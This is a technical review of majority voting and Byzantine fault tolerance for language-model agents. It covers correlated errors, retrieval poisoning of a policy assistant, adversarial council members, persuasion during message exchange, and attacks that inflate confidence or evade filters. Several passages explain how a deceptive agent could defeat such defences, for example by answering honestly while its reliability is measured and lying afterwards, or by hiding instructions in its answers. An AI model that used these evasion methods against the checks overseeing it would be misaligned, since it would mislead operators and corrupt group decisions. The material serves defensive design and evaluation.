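Asking one model the same question many times and taking a vote removes only the random part of its error. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues prove that as the number of answers grows, the vote's accuracy on a question tends to 100% if the model is more likely to give the right answer than any single wrong one, and to zero if some wrong answer is more likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. In a vote over 1,000 answers, the probability that the wrong answer gets more votes than the right one is over 95%.

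When copies of a small model extracted facts from heart surgery notes, voting raised accuracy from 70% to 74% on one measurement and left it at 94% on another.

Software engineers met the same problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task in the hope that their bugs will not coincide. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 and showed that separately written programs can fail together, as He and Yu recount in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026). He and Yu attribute such coincidences to shared specifications and difficult inputs. Language models have even more in common, since their developers train them on overlapping text.

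### When one fault reaches every voter

Suppose three agents decide by majority vote whether to delete a copy of a database. All three read the same monitoring data, which wrongly show that nobody is using the copy. Each agent reasons correctly from those data and votes to delete, so one fault in the data makes all three voters faulty.

He and Yu measure this risk by the smallest number of separate faults that can reach enough voters to decide the vote. If a decision needs m votes and no single fault reaches more than r voters, this number is at least m/r, rounded up. It is at most m, because each voter can also fail alone. If three of five voters share a source and a decision needs three votes, the number is one.

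Adding voters cannot raise the count if the threshold stays at three, because the original three voters can still decide the vote. Raising the threshold to four would make the count two. No threshold can raise the count if all the voters rely on the same source.

He and Yu simulated three voters deciding whether to approve unsafe actions while one source of evidence was false. The table gives the percentage of unsafe actions that the vote approved.

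| Voters | Two of three votes needed | All three needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one source | 97.3 | 74.4 |
| Three models, one source | 96.8 | 72.7 |
| One model, three sources | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| Three models, three sources | 6.7 | 0.1 |

The researchers chose the failure probabilities, so the table illustrates the argument but does not test real models. The simulation also left out errors that come from the model itself, so the third row does not show that one model is enough. With separate sources, the voters disagreed in about 91% of cases with a false source, up from 26%, and this disagreement would warn an operator that something was wrong.

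Sources that look separate may have a common origin. For example, two monitoring services that query the same database will both be wrong if the database is wrong.

### Adding honest errors to the fault limit

*The Honest Quorum Problem* keeps f for the number of Byzantine voters and adds two limits for honest voters. The limit e is the largest number of honest voters expected to endorse the same false answer, and u is the largest number who might fail to support a right answer because they reject it, abstain or respond too late. Each limit holds with a stated probability, such as 99%.

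Within these limits, a false answer gets at most f + e votes. A right answer gets at least n − f − u, even if every Byzantine voter opposes it. A trusted server that requires q matching votes should therefore choose q so that

f + e < q ≤ n − f − u.

Such a q exists only if n is at least 2f + e + u + 1, which becomes the usual 2f + 1 when honest voters never fail. With ten voters, e = 3 and u = 2, a threshold of six tolerates two Byzantine voters, the most any threshold can tolerate. Without honest errors, the same group could tolerate four.

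Adding copies of the same model doesn't solve the problem, because e grows with n. He and Yu prove that if a group of copies is large enough to win the vote, the vote fails at least as often as the whole group fails together. If the whole group fails together on 2% of questions, more copies cannot reduce the vote's error rate below 2%.

An attacker who can choose questions that mislead many honest models may not need to control any voter. The value of e measured on ordinary questions does not apply to questions chosen this way. He and Yu therefore distinguish limits that hold on average from limits that hold for every question the system might receive.

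### How a consistent minority wins

A vote can also fail when honest voters word the same answer differently. If the server counts only identical texts, two colluders who send the same sentence can beat any number of honest voters whose sentences all differ.

In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) studied this effect in an assistant that answers questions about company policy from stored notes. The attacker adds one false note to ten true ones. The system answers each question five times, each time using five of the 11 notes drawn at random, and then takes a vote. In a typical failure, two answers give the same false spending limit and the other three are differently worded versions of "I don't know", so the false answer wins with two votes.

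The attack succeeded in 14 of 15 scenarios when the system counted identical texts. It succeeded in only two when a language model labelled the same answers "correct", "malicious" or "neither" and the system counted the labels. In 450 further trials, however, the attack beat the labelled vote 37.8% of the time, up from 13.3% in the first 15 scenarios. Sharma did not repeat the count of identical texts at that scale, so the size of the improvement from labelling is uncertain.

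Labels cannot help when most of the answers are false. Each draw includes the false note with probability 5/11, so at least three of the five draws include it 41.5% of the time. When the system drew from 20 notes, the probability of at least three such draws fell to 10.4%, and the attack's measured success rate fell to 8.0%. With three false notes among 13, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time.

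### What voting on meanings requires

When votes are counted by meaning, the result depends on the judge that compares the answers. A single error by the judge, or an attack on it, can decide the vote however many models answered. A judge that can tell correct answers from malicious ones must also already have considerable information about the right answer. Using the judge only to check whether two answers mean the same thing is safer, but its mistakes can still split an honest majority or merge a false answer with a true one.

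Sharma checked the judge by comparing its labels with another model's on 84 answers, and the two models agreed on 97.6% of them. But both models came from Anthropic, and no person labelled the answers, so the check could have missed errors they share. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it makes the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company.

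Where possible, the server can require answers in a fixed format, such as a dollar amount or one option from a list, so that it can compare them directly without a judge.

### Councils with persistent adversaries

The server can learn which voters to trust if the same ones answer many questions. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) tested this on councils of three different models, one or two of which were instructed to argue for wrong answers on every question.

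Their method estimates each member's reliability p from about 25 questions with known answers. In its simplest form, each vote gets the weight

ln(p/(1 − p)).

A member who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, and one who is right 20% of the time gets a weight of −1.39, so a "no" from the second member counts as evidence for "yes". If two members who are right 20% of the time vote "no" and the 60% member votes "yes", the weighted vote is "yes".

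The table gives accuracy in percent. The error-pattern version also learns which wrong answers each member tends to give.

| Rule | Yes-or-no, one adversary | Yes-or-no, two adversaries | Four options, one adversary | Four options, two adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.3 | 36.9 | 67.1 | 43.3 |
| Reliability weights | 79.4 | 73.4 | 73.3 | 69.8 |
| Error patterns | 81.2 | 89.2 | 75.2 | 72.1 |
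| Logistic regression on the votes | 81.4 | 86.5 | 81.3 | 74.3 |
| Reliability estimated without known answers | 66.4 | 17.8 | 77.4 | 0.1 |

These methods can succeed with two adversaries out of three because they use labelled questions, just as Zeno can tolerate a malicious majority because it uses trusted examples. Without the labelled questions, the server can estimate reliability only from how often members agree, and it rates the two adversaries as reliable because they agree with each other.

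The members of this council also exchanged messages over three rounds, which made the attack more effective. With two adversaries on yes-or-no questions, reliability weights reached 93.3% when the server used only the members' initial, separate answers and 73.6% when it used all three rounds.

An adversary can defeat the method by answering honestly while the server estimates reliability and lying afterwards. If the adversary moves to a different seat for each question, the server cannot identify the unreliable seat. Stan and Napoletano acknowledge both limits and leave open how well the method would work against attackers who know the voting rule. An adversary could at least avoid helping the server by answering yes-or-no questions at random, which would bring its weight close to zero.

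The council's models also made mistakes together. Stan and Napoletano report that unanimous answers were wrong 18% of the time. The models had reliabilities of about 0.74, 0.68 and 0.68, so if their errors had been independent, unanimous yes-or-no answers would have been wrong only about 7% of the time. The models exchanged messages, which may explain part of the difference.

An earlier method, from *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025), scores the group's answer after every question and adjusts each agent's credibility according to its contribution. The tests included teams with three adversaries out of five. In one version, the agents did not communicate, and a server turned their answers into vectors and chose the one closest to their credibility-weighted average. Credibility scores increased the number of correct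 answers, but the method needs a reliable score for every answer. All agents start with equal credibility, so a malicious majority has the most influence at the start.

### Byzantine fault tolerance as an AI safety measure

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running several AI systems in parallel and acting only on decisions that enough of them support. They recommend 3f + 1 systems to tolerate f faulty ones. In one of their examples, a self-driving car has five decision modules. Four identify an object on the road as a plastic bag and vote to continue, while the fifth mistakes it for a person and votes to brake, so the car continues. They offer such examples but no experiments.

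The main objection is that the four systems could be wrong for the same reason. deVadoss and Artzt concede that the guarantee fails if one design flaw affects more than f systems. The theory allows the f faulty participants to collude, although their paper describes it as assuming independent faults. Correlation matters because it makes any particular f below the total number of systems harder to justify.

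One proposed remedy is to make the systems as different as possible, with different algorithms, training data, hardware and suppliers. The Space Shuttle, for example, had four computers running the same software and a fifth running independently written software as a backup. Diversity can help against attacks aimed at one model. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports that a committee of seven mixed models cut an attack's success rate from 73.8% to 19.3%. Diversity helps less against shared mistakes, because models from different companies often choose the same wrong option. Giving the systems different evidence, or adding a simple rule-based check, would address causes of shared mistakes that changing suppliers does not.

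Another possible reply is to raise the voting threshold when a mistake would do more harm. deVadoss and Artzt suggest requiring unanimity for extremely sensitive actions. In the car example, requiring unanimity to continue would make the car brake. However, one faulty module could then stop the car at any time, and unanimity still fails if every module makes the same mistake. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that systems with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision.

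The proposal works best against faults that affect one system at a time, such as a hardware failure or a break-in at one supplier. For those faults, fewer than 3f + 1 systems can be enough. Three systems rather than four can tolerate one fault if a trusted component counts the votes, every honest vote arrives in time, and the honest systems agree.

### Choosing voters and recomputing the threshold

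A designer can choose the voters as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble those the system will face, including difficult and deliberately misleading ones. If none of 300 representative questions produces a joint failure, the true rate could still be about 1%.
2. Have every candidate model answer separately, and record the answers themselves as well as whether they were right. For each question, count the largest group that gave the same wrong answer.
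3. List what the voters share: base model, company, prompt, documents and tools. If an attacker could take over one company's models, f must be at least the number of voters from that company.
4. Replace voters that often fail with the others, and give the remaining ones separate sources of evidence where possible. A less accurate model may be worth including if it makes different mistakes, but the group should still be compared with the best single model.
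5. Estimate e and u for the chosen group on questions not used to select it, then look for a threshold q that satisfies the condition above.
6. Repeat the measurements whenever a model, prompt or source changes.

For example, suppose three companies each supply three of the nine voters, and an attacker might control one company. Then f is 3. If e is 2 and u is 1 among the other six voters, q must be at least 6 to reject false answers but at most 5 to accept right ones, so no threshold works. With one voter from each of nine companies, f falls to 1. Even if e rises to 3 and u to 2, a threshold of 5 or 6 works.

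If no threshold works, the designer needs different voters, better evidence or a person to make the decision. Lowering q until the system returns an answer would let false answers through.

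## Language model agents that exchange messages before deciding

When agents read each other's answers before deciding, a malicious agent can persuade honest ones to change their answers, but an honest agent can point out a mistake that others then correct. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) measured both effects in groups of five language models that answered separately, read all five answers, revised their own and then voted. When one or two of the five had instructions to favour a false answer, the group was on average 5.2 percentage points less accurate than a vote without any exchange. When three or four had such instructions, it was 4.0 points more accurate.

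### How persuasion changes f

Suppose ten agents answer a yes-or-no question. Three are Byzantine, and all seven honest agents are right, so the right answer wins 7–3. If two honest agents change their minds after reading the Byzantine agents' arguments, the vote is tied, and if three do, the false answer wins. In general, if s honest agents switch from the right answer to the false one, the right answer wins only when

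n > 2(f + s).

A persuaded agent therefore harms the group as much as an additional Byzantine agent would, even though it follows the procedure and isn't malicious. In He and Yu's terms for honest errors, it adds one to e because it endorses a false answer, and one to u because it no longer supports the right one. Values of e and u measured when agents answer separately don't apply once they exchange messages.

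*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the number of compromised agents can also grow while a system is running, for example when a harmful prompt spreads from one agent to the next. The classical guarantees still hold in this case if f counts every agent compromised by the time the group decides, because the proofs allow a Byzantine participant to behave well for as long as it likes. The survey's conclusion that the guarantees do not apply to such systems is therefore too strong. In practice, though, nobody may know a safe upper limit for f.

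Berdoz and colleagues report that Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, found that a single deceptive agent could cancel the performance gains of a "mixture of agents", a system in which models build on each other's answers.

Exchanging messages can also reduce the number of honest mistakes, especially when agents can check an answer for themselves. Any competent agent can redo a calculation, whereas a lieutenant in the Byzantine generals problem cannot work out by reasoning what order the commander gave. Whether exchanging messages helps therefore depends on how many agents it corrects and how many it misleads.

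### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz and colleagues tested whether language model agents can agree when none of them cares about the result. Each run of their game works as follows:

1. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50.
2. In each round, every agent sends all the others a number and a short justification. A Byzantine agent may choose any number, but it has to send everyone the same one.
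3. The agents vote on whether to stop. The run ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

Agreement is valid if all honest agents hold the same number when they stop and one of them started with that number. In 600 runs without Byzantine agents, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement.

| Runs without Byzantine agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
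| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that Byzantine agents may exist | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, not warned | 75.4% |

The agents that received no warning also took about half as long to agree. The paper describes their prompt as leaving out any mention of Byzantine agents, but the printed prompt tells them that everyone is honest and that they should trust each other. This reassurance may therefore explain part of the difference of 16 percentage points.

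The researchers then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B. Valid agreement became less common, but the honest agents rarely stopped on an invalid result. Most failed runs reached the time limit without a decision.

The game's rules may have contributed to this stalling. With four Byzantine agents among 12, stopping takes eight votes, so a single honest agent that keeps voting to continue can block the decision. Warned agents also received inconsistent instructions. They were told that all agents had to propose the same number to win, but also that Byzantine agents might never agree and that this was acceptable. An honest agent that waited for everyone to agree might never vote to stop.

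No procedure can guarantee valid agreement, as the paper defines it, with even one Byzantine agent. If nine agents first name nine different numbers, whichever one they settle on could be the Byzantine agent's. A common number within the honest range is much easier to guarantee. Everyone sees the same list, so each agent can take the median of the first-round numbers, using the lower of the two middle values if the list has an even length. A short program would reach agreement this way in one round whenever fewer than half of the agents are Byzantine. With no Byzantine agents, the agreement would also always be valid.

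The experiment used only one family of small models and one set of instructions for the Byzantine agents. The larger model did much better than the smaller one, so the 41.6% figure is a poor guide to how the strongest current models would perform.

### Filtering the numbers in code

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. They dropped the requirement that the agreed number be one an honest agent had started with, and they ended each run after a fixed number of rounds instead of holding a vote. They kept fifteen honest agents and increased the number of Byzantine ones, some of which pushed towards 0 and others towards 50.

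In half of the comparison, the honest agents saw every number. In the other half, ordinary code removed the B largest and B smallest numbers, where B is the number of Byzantine agents, and the model saw only the rest before choosing its next number. The table shows how often all honest agents ended with the same number. Temperature controls how random a model's output is.

| Temperature | Two Byzantine, no filter | Two Byzantine, filter | Four Byzantine, no filter | Four Byzantine, filter |
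|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, so the differences between temperatures are uncertain, but the effect of the filter is clear. Four Byzantine agents out of 19 is 21%, well below one third. Giving the unfiltered agents up to 30 rounds did not reliably help.

The filter also kept working when more than a third of the agents were Byzantine. Anand and Pappas explain that exceeding the one-third limit means only that some attack can succeed, so a weaker attack may still fail. The limit here was also one half rather than one third, because no agent could send conflicting messages to different agents.

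Overestimating the number of attackers did not reduce agreement. A filter set for six Byzantine agents produced agreement in every run with zero, two or four of them, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of runs, respectively, without a filter. If all 15 agents are honest, removing six numbers from each end leaves each agent with only two or three from the middle of the list, so most of the agreement comes from the filtering code before the model chooses anything.

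The attack was easy to filter out because the Byzantine agents sent extreme numbers and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could evade the filter by sending numbers within the range of the honest agents' values. The models would then still have to settle on one of the remaining numbers, which they do badly. Having the code take the median would avoid this problem.

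The filter's benefit also depended on the network. In a second experiment, agents received messages only from their neighbours, in a well-connected network that met the theoretical condition for tolerating up to four Byzantine agents. The honest agents usually agreed even without a filter, so filtering added little.

### Six "Byzantine" agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of seven language model agents can reach the right answer even when six are Byzantine. Their method, CP-WBFT, gives more influence to agents that are more confident:

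1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour has a higher score.
3. The group returns the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only if there is a tie.

In the simpler version, each agent's score is the confidence it states. In the other, a classifier trained on answers labelled right or wrong estimates the agent's confidence from the model's internal activations. The table gives the percentage of questions that fully connected groups answered correctly.

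| Source of the confidence score | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Safety judgements (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own statement | 90% | 30% |
| Classifier on internal activations | 100% | 100% |

These results do not refute the one-third limit, because the "Byzantine" agents were weaker models, not malicious ones. When agents stated their own confidence, for example, the honest agent was GPT-4o mini and the six Byzantine ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo. The printed prompts contain instructions to give a helpful, step-by-step solution and none to mislead. In the mathematics test, 70% of all answers were right before the agents exchanged anything, so even if the honest agent was always right, the other six must have been right 65% of the time.

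The fault limit covers the worst that f participants could do, so a group that survives one mild kind of fault does not contradict it. The proof also assumes that honest participants cannot check a claim themselves, but a strong model can check a school mathematics problem.

The choice of questions also favoured the method. Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task and picked ones that stronger models tended to answer correctly and weaker models did not. In the tests with the classifier, exactly one answer in seven was right at the start, so the classifier had to find the better model's answer. It was 84% to 95% accurate on separate test examples, which makes it a useful source of trusted information, much like the labelled examples in earlier methods. But it takes every agent's internal activations as input, and a malicious participant who controls its own model could supply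 false ones.

A single real attacker can make the version with self-reported confidence fail. Suppose six honest agents report the right answer with confidence 0.95 and one attacker reports a false answer with confidence 1. In a fully connected group, all six honest agents adopt the false answer in step 2. Even without step 2, the false answer would win in step 3 because its average confidence is higher.

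### Letting the receiver judge

Lee and colleagues tested this attack and proposed a method in which agents ignore the confidence that others claim. In Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. In every round, it then does the following:

1. It sends its answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. It asks its own model to score how likely each neighbour's answer is to be correct.
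3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It shows its model the remaining answers with their scores and asks for a revised answer, which may be the same as before.

Suppose F is 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. It discards the last three and keeps the one scored 0.7. The procedure adapts W-MSR, described earlier, but discards only low values because a high score is desirable. The network must be (F + 1)-robust so that discarding F messages cannot split it into isolated groups.

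The main tests used seven agents: four strong models, two weaker ones and one attacker. The attacker sent stored answers from a weak model and reported a confidence of 1. In the last test in the table, attackers replaced the two weaker models. The table shows the accuracy of the strong agents in fully connected groups before and after six rounds.

| Questions | Strong model | Attackers | CP-WBFT, before and after | SAC, before and after |
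|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from MATH | GPT-4o mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 on common sense | GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

With CP-WBFT, a single attacker misled most or all of the strong agents in some tests. SAC largely prevented this and also raised the weaker agents' accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 55%.

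The last test also shows that exchange can be unnecessary. Four of the seven agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which answered every question correctly on its own, so a majority vote on the seven agents' first answers would have been right every time. A vote after six rounds of SAC was right on 93.3% of questions. SAC also takes n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds, which is 91 calls for seven agents and six rounds, while a vote on separate answers takes seven.

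With receiver-side scoring, an attacker cannot set its own score but can still influence it. The score comes from a language model that reads the attacker's text, so a plausible false proof or instructions hidden in the answer might earn a high score. The attackers in these tests tried neither, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of attack. They also warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them.

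### When most agents favour the same false answer

*The Consensus Trap* proves a limit for votes that consider only final answers and treat all agents and all possible answers alike. No such rule can do both of the following:

- choose the right answer more than half the time whenever fewer than half of the agents are corrupted
- choose it at least half the time when corrupted agents have a bare majority

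Suppose three of five agents answer A and the other two answer B. If the two who answered B are corrupted, a rule that withstands a corrupted minority must return A more than half the time. If the three who answered A are corrupted, the rule receives the same five answers, so it still returns A more than half the time, although A is now false. This argument does not cover rules that weight agents by their past accuracy or rules that also use the agents' reasoning.

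The paper's own method lets agents influence each other's reasoning before anyone has finished an answer:

1. One agent reads the question and begins a response of up to 100 tokens.
2. The next agent reads the unfinished response and continues it. The agents take turns in a fixed order until the response is complete.
3. The group produces five responses in this way and votes on their final answers.

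In the paper's example, three of five travel assistants have secret instructions to recommend a sponsored hotel that is too small for the group. A vote would choose that hotel, but if the assistants take turns writing a single response, an honest one can state partway through that the hotel has too few rooms, and the others must continue from that sentence.

In the main tests, each corrupted agent's prompt included a sentence claiming that a particular wrong answer was definitely correct. The table gives accuracy in percent on AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

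| Model | None corrupted | Three of five corrupted, vote | Three of five corrupted, taking turns | All five corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.5 | 11.1 | 68.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.1 | 66.7 | 87.0 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 82.8 | 17.2 | 54.7 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 82.0 | 77.3 | 77.3 | 61.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 84.4 | 26.5 | 55.6 | 13.3 |

Across all five models and six question sets, taking turns was 25.1 percentage points more accurate than a vote when three or four agents were corrupted. With one or two corrupted agents, the average difference was 0.1 points. On one model and one set of hardware, taking turns took about 10% longer than a vote, although it needed roughly five times as many requests.

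According to the theory behind the method, a full cycle of turns by two honest and three corrupted agents makes progress on average if the two honest turns help more than the three corrupted turns harm. The researchers measured how each turn changed the log-odds of the right answer against the false one for Llama 3.3 70B on 32 questions. An honest turn raised the log-odds by 0.35 on average and a corrupted turn lowered them by 0.05, so a full cycle raised them by about 0.56.

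The corrupted agents did so little harm partly because they were misled rather than malicious. Each had read a false hint but still followed the procedure and could respond to good reasoning in the shared text. Qwen3-30B, for example, was right on 61.7% of the algebra problems even when all five agents had the hint.

A truly Byzantine agent could do much more damage by using its first turn to state a false answer and end the response, since the published algorithm ends a response as soon as any agent outputs the end-of-text marker. Every agent contributes to all five responses, so it could do this to each one still unfinished at its turn. Taking turns may therefore fail with one Byzantine agent out of five, whereas a vote on separate answers tolerates two if the honest agents agree.

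The method is therefore best suited to honest agents that may have read the same misleading text. If outsiders control some agents, the server would at least have to prevent any single agent from ending a response on its own.

### Combining scores with a geometric median

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, limit persuasion by separating the agents that answer from those that judge. Their system, DecentLLMs, works as follows:

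1. Worker agents answer the question without seeing each other's answers.
2. Evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts.
3. The evaluators share their scores through a broadcast protocol that prevents equivocation.
4. For each answer, code computes the geometric median of the evaluators' five-number score vectors. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

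Lee and colleagues call the rule in step 4 a geometric mean, but the formula for DecentLLMs is the geometric median. The difference matters because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single evaluator could reduce it to zero by giving a score of zero.

Jo and Park tested DecentLLMs on one example with eight honest evaluators and up to seven Byzantine ones. The Byzantine evaluators gave full marks to a Byzantine worker's false answer and zero to all the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators and the false one with seven. With seven, the geometric median was too inaccurate to rank the answers correctly, but it had not broken down, because seven of 15 is less than half. The paper nevertheless treats seven as beyond the rule's limit. The bound from Chen, Su and Xu limits the error to 8 times the spread of the honest scores with six Byzantine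 evaluators and 16 times with seven.

An ordinary median of the total scores might have done better than the geometric median. In the paper's table of honest scores, the best answer's lowest total is 66, and the false answer's highest is 39. Adding seven zeros to the best answer's scores and seven 100s to the false answer's gives medians of 66 and 39, so the best answer still wins. This is only one example, but it suggests that the designer should compare simpler rules before choosing the geometric median.

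A robust rule cannot correct for honest evaluators who misjudge an answer. In the same example, one wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0, which fell between the scores of two right ones, 83.8 and 80.4. The Byzantine worker was easier to detect because its answers contained advertisements and altered numbers.

DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 questions correctly. The paper compares this with 64 and 50 for two voting systems, but the researchers did not run those systems. They assumed that each would accept an answer of a certain rank among the workers' answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well real voting systems would do.

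### What to leave to the models

Ordinary code should count votes, discard extreme values and decide when the agents stop, because it applies the same rule every time, whatever the agents argue. The models are needed to answer questions, check reasoning and score answers. Using code for the rest would remove most of the stalling that Berdoz and colleagues observed, but would not make the models' answers more accurate.

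A model that combines the agents' answers must also be trustworthy. In one version of Ebrahimi and colleagues' credibility method, five agents, including three adversaries, exchanged messages before a coordinating language model wrote the final answer. With Qwen2.5 7B, giving the coordinator each agent's credibility score raised accuracy on school mathematics from 65% to 75.5%. But the method assumes that nobody has compromised the coordinator, even though the coordinator reads text that adversaries wrote.

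A designer who wants agents to exchange messages can divide the work as follows:

1. The code collects and stores every agent's answer before any agent sees another's.
2. It delivers the same messages to all agents, either from a trusted server or through a broadcast protocol that prevents equivocation.
3. The agents read the messages, score them and revise their answers for a fixed number of rounds. The code ignores any confidence that an agent claims for itself.
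4. The code applies the chosen vote or median to both the stored answers and the revised ones. If the two results differ, it returns no answer or asks a person to decide.

Keeping the first answers is useful because exchange sometimes makes the result worse, as it did in the councils that Stan and Napoletano tested.

Before using the system, the designer should test it on questions with known answers, with f agents instructed to argue for a false one. For each question, the designer counts how many honest agents switch from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. If few switch to the right answer, a vote on separate answers takes less computation and is probably safer. The largest number who switch to the false answer on any question is an estimate of s. If f = 2 and all ten agents would otherwise be right, the group still reaches the right answer when two honest agents are persuaded,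 but three would produce a tie.
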